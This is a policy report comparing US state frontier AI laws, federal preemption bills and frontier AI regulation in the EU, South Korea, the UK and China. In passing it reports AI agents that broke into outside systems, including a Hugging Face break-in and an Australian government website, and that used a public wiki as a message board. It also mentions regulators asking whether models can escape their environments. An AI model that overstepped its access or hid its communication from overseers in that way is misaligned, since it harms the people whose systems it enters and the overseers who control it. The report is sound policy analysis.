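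Illinois's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois law includes the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped, but not the larger fines or the ban on dangerous releases.

All three laws will be in force from 1 January 2027, except for Illinois's framework and audit duties, which Davis Wright Tremaine says take effect in 2028.

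### The moratorium and the litigation task force

Congress first considered preempting state AI laws in 2025, with a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing them. The proposal would have blocked most state rules on AI models and automated decisions without replacing them with federal rules. Its supporters later offered a five-year compromise, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

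President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In his order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. He asked White House advisers to draft a law that would preempt state AI rules, except on matters such as child safety and states' own use of AI.

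An executive order can't preempt a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade judges. One of its arguments, that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, is hard to win. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold in the state, although most of the affected farms were elsewhere. SB 53 similarly affects companies outside California, but it applies the same rules to companies in the state.

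The order's free-speech argument is a more serious threat to transparency laws. The order singles out state laws that might violate the First Amendment by making companies disclose information. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on their content policies, reasoning that the state was compelling them to speak on controversial subjects. A developer could make the same argument against a duty to publish its views on catastrophic risk. California could answer that a transparency report mostly contains facts about a product, such as its release date and test results.

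The order did not deter the states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month, Illinois passed its law the following year, and SB 53 is still in force.

### What the federal bills would displace

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have imposed federal duties and, in exchange, barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people used AI models.

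Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a document from Trahan's office that said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The document said the draft would also preempt a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) likewise concluded that the draft's clause could preempt all three frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* was wrong about the frontier laws when it reported that the draft would not override the state laws.

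The word "development" was the draft's main weakness. For example, a state might require a chatbot company to prevent its product from encouraging self-harm. If the company could comply only by retraining the model, a court would have to decide whether the state was regulating development or use.

Trahan told reporters a week later that the text was open to changes, but that "something needs to happen this year", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). Seven weeks after the draft, she and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with a narrower preemption clause. According to a release on Capitol Releases, the change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft because it would have barred states from even light transparency rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation was less satisfied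 and called for further changes in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

| Measure | State rules affected | How long | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | Most rules on AI models and automated decisions | Ten years, later five | The Senate removed it |
| Executive order (December 2025) | Whichever laws the government challenges successfully | Until a president revokes it | In force |
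| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Laws specifically regulating model development | Three years | The sponsors introduced a narrower bill instead |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Developers' transparency, outside audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk | No expiry date | Not enacted; Trahan has proposed revisions |
| SAFE AI Act outline (November 2026) | States could adopt stronger protections | Not applicable | No bill introduced |

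The FRONTIER Act's clause covers a narrower range of subjects, but it is permanent. The bill text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas listed in the table. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, set rules for their own purchases, and apply general laws that don't target AI developers. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue, because it relies on an unfair competition law that covers every business.

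Three features of the text could produce results that its sponsors may not want.

The word "new" could refer only to obligations that states create after the bill passes, in which case SB 53 would survive. But the clause also stops states from enforcing such obligations, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that the clause matches preemption to the functions the federal act takes over. That suggests the sponsors mean to displace existing duties as well.

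Preemption could also leave a gap between the state and federal rules. The preemption clause has no delayed start, but large developers would have up to a year to write a federal safety framework and arrange an audit. If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027, California might have to stop enforcing its framework duty that day, while the federal duty might not begin until 1 July 2028. Illinois's audit duty begins in January 2028, so its first audits might never happen. Congress could fix this by delaying preemption until the federal duties began.

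The bill would also displace the mildest kind of state rule, a duty to publish a safety framework, but none of the three areas covers a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down or a ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous one. Read literally, the clause would let California enact those parts of SB 1047, though a developer would argue in court that they conflicted with the federal scheme.

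Models below the compute threshold raise a similar problem. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, so California could arguably still require transparency reports for models trained with 9×10^25 operations. But the paragraph on incident reporting refers to incidents involving "an AI model", with no minimum size, so a state might be unable to require incident reports even about models that federal law doesn't cover.

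A separate provision would limit state liability law. If a licensed verification organisation assessed a model that later caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the organisation only in federal court, only for death or serious physical injury, and only by proving wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. This protection might persuade more firms to enter a risky business, but it would also make careless verifiers much less afraid of being sued. Their main incentive to be careful would be the threat of losing their licence.

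### Where the bills stand in December

The Hugging Face break-in increased the pressure on Congress. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the bill, wanted the committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models. That month, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer called for immediate action (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

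On 19 November, Trahan proposed revisions that would preserve stronger state rules, and Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released their outline of the SAFE AI Act. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would give the government emergency power to stop a dangerous model. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling". The idea of a floor has some Republican support, as Maloy, a Republican from Utah, wants to leave room for her state to set its own safeguards. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's text.

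Neither the revisions nor the outline has legal effect. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. Control of Congress also changes that month, and Democrats who accepted preemption in June in exchange for Republican votes will have less reason to accept it. But Trump will still be president, and in his December 2025 order he called for a law that preempts the states. He could veto a bill that sets federal minimum standards and lets states go further, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

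### One incident, three deadlines

The sponsors argue that a national rule would spare developers a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Developers sell frontier models nationwide, so the strictest state can in effect set the rule for the whole country, even though most Americans can't vote there. A single federal office could also see every report and hire specialists whom three state offices would otherwise have to compete for.

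Supporters of a floor answer that states acted while Congress didn't, and that a state can correct a bad rule sooner than Congress can. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, objected that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

Lawyers disagree about whether the state laws form a patchwork. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) think the Illinois law adds to one. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three state laws as "essentially a national framework".

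The three laws set different deadlines for reporting incidents, but the deadlines don't conflict. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, a developer discovers that it lost control of a model and that someone was injured as a result, but the danger has passed. New York and Illinois require a report by 9 a.m. on Thursday, 4 March, and California requires one by 16 March. Because the laws define the incident identically, the developer can write one report and send it to all three states by Thursday.

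A national rule with the 15-day deadline from the June draft would save this developer two filings, but officials in New York and Illinois might get the report 12 days later, if at all. Under a federal floor with the same deadline, they would still get it on Thursday, but the developer would have to file with four offices. Filing another copy of a short report is a trivial cost for a company that spent at least tens of millions of dollars on computing to train its model.

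The FRONTIER Act improves on the state laws by defining an incident more broadly, to include the theft of model weights even if nobody is hurt. But a federal floor with the same definition would achieve this without preemption.

Differences in how states interpret their laws are harder for developers to manage than differences in deadlines. California officials decided that the Hugging Face break-in wasn't reportable, but New York's new office could interpret the same wording differently. A cautious developer can still comply everywhere by reporting whenever any state might require it, though it may then face several investigations into the same event.

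The argument for a single rule is stronger for audits. If ten states followed Illinois but each set its own standard for auditors, a developer might have to give ten firms access to its most sensitive records. That would increase the risk of a leak, and repeating the audits would not improve safety. Congress could preempt duplicate audits, or require states to accept an audit that met a federal standard, and still set only a minimum for incident reporting and transparency that states could exceed.

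To reduce duplicate reports, SB 53 already lets California's emergency office designate federal reporting rules that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer can then satisfy the state duty by following the federal rule. If Congress set a 72-hour deadline and the other two states adopted the same provision, the developer in the example could file once, by Thursday, and no state would have to give up its law. California could withdraw the designation if the federal rule became too weak.

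## How the European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and China have proceeded

Unlike Congress, the European Union and South Korea have passed laws that impose duties on frontier developers. The United Kingdom promised such a law in 2024 but has since decided against it. China requires companies to test and register AI services before offering them to the public, regardless of the model's size.

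### How model duties entered the AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their use, classing software for screening job applicants as high-risk but not spam filters. It imposed no duties on general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still working on the text, and the EU "scrambled" to cover generative models, according to CSIS.

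In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for binding duties on developers of all foundation models. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. Two promising start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had argued against the duties.

Negotiators agreed on two tiers of obligations in December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, while the testing, incident-reporting and security duties apply only to models with systemic risk. The agreement included the code the three governments wanted, but as a way to comply with binding duties rather than a replacement for them.

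The duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

### Negotiating the Code of Practice

The Act states the duties for systemic-risk models in a few sentences. The Commission's AI Office asked 13 independent experts to expand them into a Code of Practice, and nearly 1,000 companies, academics and campaign groups took part. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and finished the Code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties began.

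In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft Code. In early July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main remaining duties. The Commission refused, and the duties for model providers began on schedule.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter because it objected to the copyright chapter. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

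Meta's objection to the Code's scope had some basis, because the Code normally expects outside evaluators and the Act, as CSIS notes, doesn't require them. But Meta still has to comply with the Act, even though it can use a different method from the Code's, and the Commission has warned companies that don't sign to expect more requests for information. xAI's choice suggests that, for a reluctant company, other parts of the Code were harder to accept than the rules on catastrophic risk.

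### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before the Office's powers began on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office then opened a complaint tool for the public, a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model.

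The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their safety duties. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the questions covered how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

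Later coverage often puts the number of companies at more than 30. According to Euractiv, that is how many received the questions about copyright, while the safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request, and ignoring that request can lead to a fine.

Virkkunen said in August that some developers had received no request because they were already in close contact with the Commission. For OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked outsiders, this informal approach did not last long. In October she confirmed that both had received binding requests, as had several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one question was whether the developers run their models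 in environments the models can't escape.

The Commission had meanwhile begun to talk about stronger measures. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a timeline. By 7 September OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall a model.

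A recall is still unlikely. The Commission would normally hold a structured dialogue first, in which the developer could offer commitments for the Commission to make binding. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin says a developer could also respond that it had shut the model down and switched to another. He suggests that regulators consider restricting models' internet access until developers fix the safety problems, which would do more to prevent another break-in than a recall would.

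It is also unclear whether these powers apply to a model still in testing. The Commission says the duties last "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Some lawyers disagree, citing the Act's exemption for testing before release. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company starts to sell or supply a product.

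The Act's notification rule supports the Commission's reading, because a developer may have to report a model before training it, long before there is a product. But this doesn't prove that every other duty starts as early. If the lawyers are right, the EU's strongest powers would not cover the kind of accident that led the Commission to threaten to use them.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

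The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU technology law, in November 2025. Its AI part, now law, postponed the rules for certain high-risk uses until December 2027 and for high-risk systems inside regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). It also banned AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

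National authorities will do much of the enforcement for high-risk systems. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point was. The AI Office enforces the duties for models itself, so it could start without waiting for the national authorities.

### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of the Act is about promoting the industry, labelling AI output and managing "high-impact" uses such as hiring and medical care. Article 32, which covers frontier systems, requires developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the science minister.

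The Act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, so the government can change the number without a vote in the assembly. 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, lists three conditions in the decree, and a system must meet all of them:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology;
- it could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

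The second condition addresses a weakness of fixed thresholds by dropping old models above 10^26 operations once they are no longer state of the art. But the decree has no equivalent to EU designation, which can bring in a dangerous model below the threshold. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 would be exempt on compute alone. In the earlier example, the start-up's model of 2×10^26 operations would meet the first condition, but the start-up could dispute whether it meets the other two.

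When the Act took effect, the science ministry said it knew of no model, Korean or foreign, that met the conditions. There is no public record of one qualifying since. Epoch AI's May 2026 list had three models above 10^26 operations, so either officials lacked reliable compute figures or they thought those models failed another condition. The ministry has not published an assessment of any of them.

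The government also promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it would not normally investigate or fine companies. "What has been suspended is the sanction, not the duty," the lawyer Lee Geun-woo writes in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, a column published by 정 (2026). Even after the grace period, the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which the rich company in the earlier example earns in 16 seconds. A developer that breaches Article 32 can be fined only if it disobeys an order to correct the problem.

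The grace period ends in January 2027 unless the government extends it. The Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked for an extension on 8 December, according to *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”* (김, 2026). The federation argues that fines would cause confusion while the detailed standards are unsettled. Small companies and start-ups also say they aren't ready.

That is a better argument for some duties than for others. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that 212 of the 461 online questions companies had sent to the ministry's help desk by September were about transparency duties such as labelling AI output. A small company confused about watermarks won't be spending tens of millions of dollars on a training run above 10^26 operations, so the government could extend the grace period for labelling and let it expire for Article 32.

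One of nine amendment bills introduced between 22 June and 3 August would let the state designate and manage models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). Its sponsors say the current law has no separate safety system for high-risk models. Article 32 was supposed to be that system, but if no model qualifies under it, their complaint is fair in practice.

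### The United Kingdom's missing bill

In November 2023 the UK's Conservative government hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, and set up what is now the AI Security Institute. It preferred voluntary testing to a new law. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models.

Labour won that July, and the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, repeated the aim but listed no bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties within the next year. In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. By June they were planning a wider bill that would also cover copyright, which meant a further delay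 of at least a year.

By December 2026 the UK government had stopped promising its own frontier AI law. 진 (2026), in *AI 경고 쏟아져도 독자 규제법 선 그은 英…"최첨단 AI 접근권만 막힐 듯"*, quotes the concern that such a law would probably only cut the country off from the most advanced AI.

Companies sometimes keep products out of strictly regulated markets. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU in 2024, citing uncertainty about the rules there. But the EU has since started enforcing its frontier duties, and its cybersecurity agency still got access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The worst loss of access so far, in June 2026, resulted from the US Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic and had nothing to do with foreign AI laws. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports a warning from Ha Jung-woo, a senior South Korean AI official, that such export controls could return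 at any time. Even if the UK gave up its law to protect its access, it could still lose that access.

Australia's government drew the opposite conclusion from the same accidents that summer. In September, OpenAI told Australian officials that AI agents had broken into a government website, and the officials thought the company had disclosed too little. In November, they announced plans for compulsory independent evaluations, incident reports and a dedicated regulator, but they have not yet set the thresholds or dates.

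The UK's AI Security Institute still depends on developers' cooperation. A company that disliked its findings could stop giving it early access without breaking any law.

### China's filing system

China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers almost any public chatbot. The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, most of them far less capable than frontier models.

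The "filing" process is stricter than its name suggests. A provider tests its own service and submits the results, then officials run further tests before they register it. Baidu and other companies opened their chatbots to the general public in August 2023 only after they had approval. For a public chatbot, this process is much closer to licensing than anything in American or European law.

China also sets numerical pass marks in a 2024 technical standard. A provider needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.

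These numbers suit the standard's main concerns (political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial rights) but would be far too lenient for requests about weapons. If each harmful request had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 different wordings would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95^20).

The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses but does not offer to the public. The first draft, from April 2023, also covered research and development, but regulators narrowed it after a public consultation. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a model that is excellent at hacking and use it internally without filing anything under these rules.

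China deals with frontier risks mainly through guidance. Version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, warns about loss of control and about AI that helps people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, but it creates no legal duties. The Chinese companies that received the EU's requests in 2026 may therefore have to tell the EU more about these risks than China's filing rules require.

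The State Council, China's cabinet, included a general AI law in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans but not in its 2025 plan. In November 2026, according to the news site ifeng, the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such standards could cover training and internal use, which the filing system leaves out. It is not yet clear whether the law will treat frontier models separately.

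### What kept, delayed or prevented binding duties

| | Binding frontier duties in December 2026 | Documented influences | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | A statute with fixed dates; the Commission refused a pause | That US pressure has made the AI Office more lenient |
| South Korea | In force since January 2026, with fines suspended | A statute; a threshold set by decree; a grace period to help companies prepare | That officials chose the conditions so that no current model would qualify |
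| United Kingdom | None | Ministers postponed the bill, then declined to legislate; concern about access to advanced AI | That pleasing the Trump administration was the main reason |
| China | None specific to frontier models | Regulators issued measures without waiting for a general AI law | That competition with the United States held up the law |

Duties set by statute have best survived changes of government. South Korea's assembly passed its Act 12 days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol, and a president from the rival party took office before it came into force. The new president could not revoke the Act by signing an order, as President Trump did with Executive Order 14110. But his ministers could suspend the fines and choose the decree's conditions, so the Act survived with very little immediate effect on frontier developers.

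Labour came to power promising a law, and the plan stalled while it was in office, so a change of government doesn't explain the British result.

Industry pressure is well documented in Brussels and Seoul, but its effect varied by jurisdiction. European companies asked for a pause in July 2025. They did not get one for the model duties, though the Omnibus later delayed the duties for high-risk systems. Korean companies got a grace period before the law took effect. In China, the exemption for research appeared after companies and academics had commented on the draft, but regulators did not say whose comments persuaded them.

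American pressure is the hardest influence to assess. The US objection to the EU's Code is on record, but the Omnibus is weak evidence that it worked, because the EU kept the model duties, which affect American companies most, on schedule while postponing rules that also burden European manufacturers and banks. The evidence that British ministers wanted to stay close to Washington comes from newspaper reports citing unnamed sources, though the government's concern about access also suggests it. No public document shows that Washington asked the UK to drop the bill or South Korea to suspend its fines.
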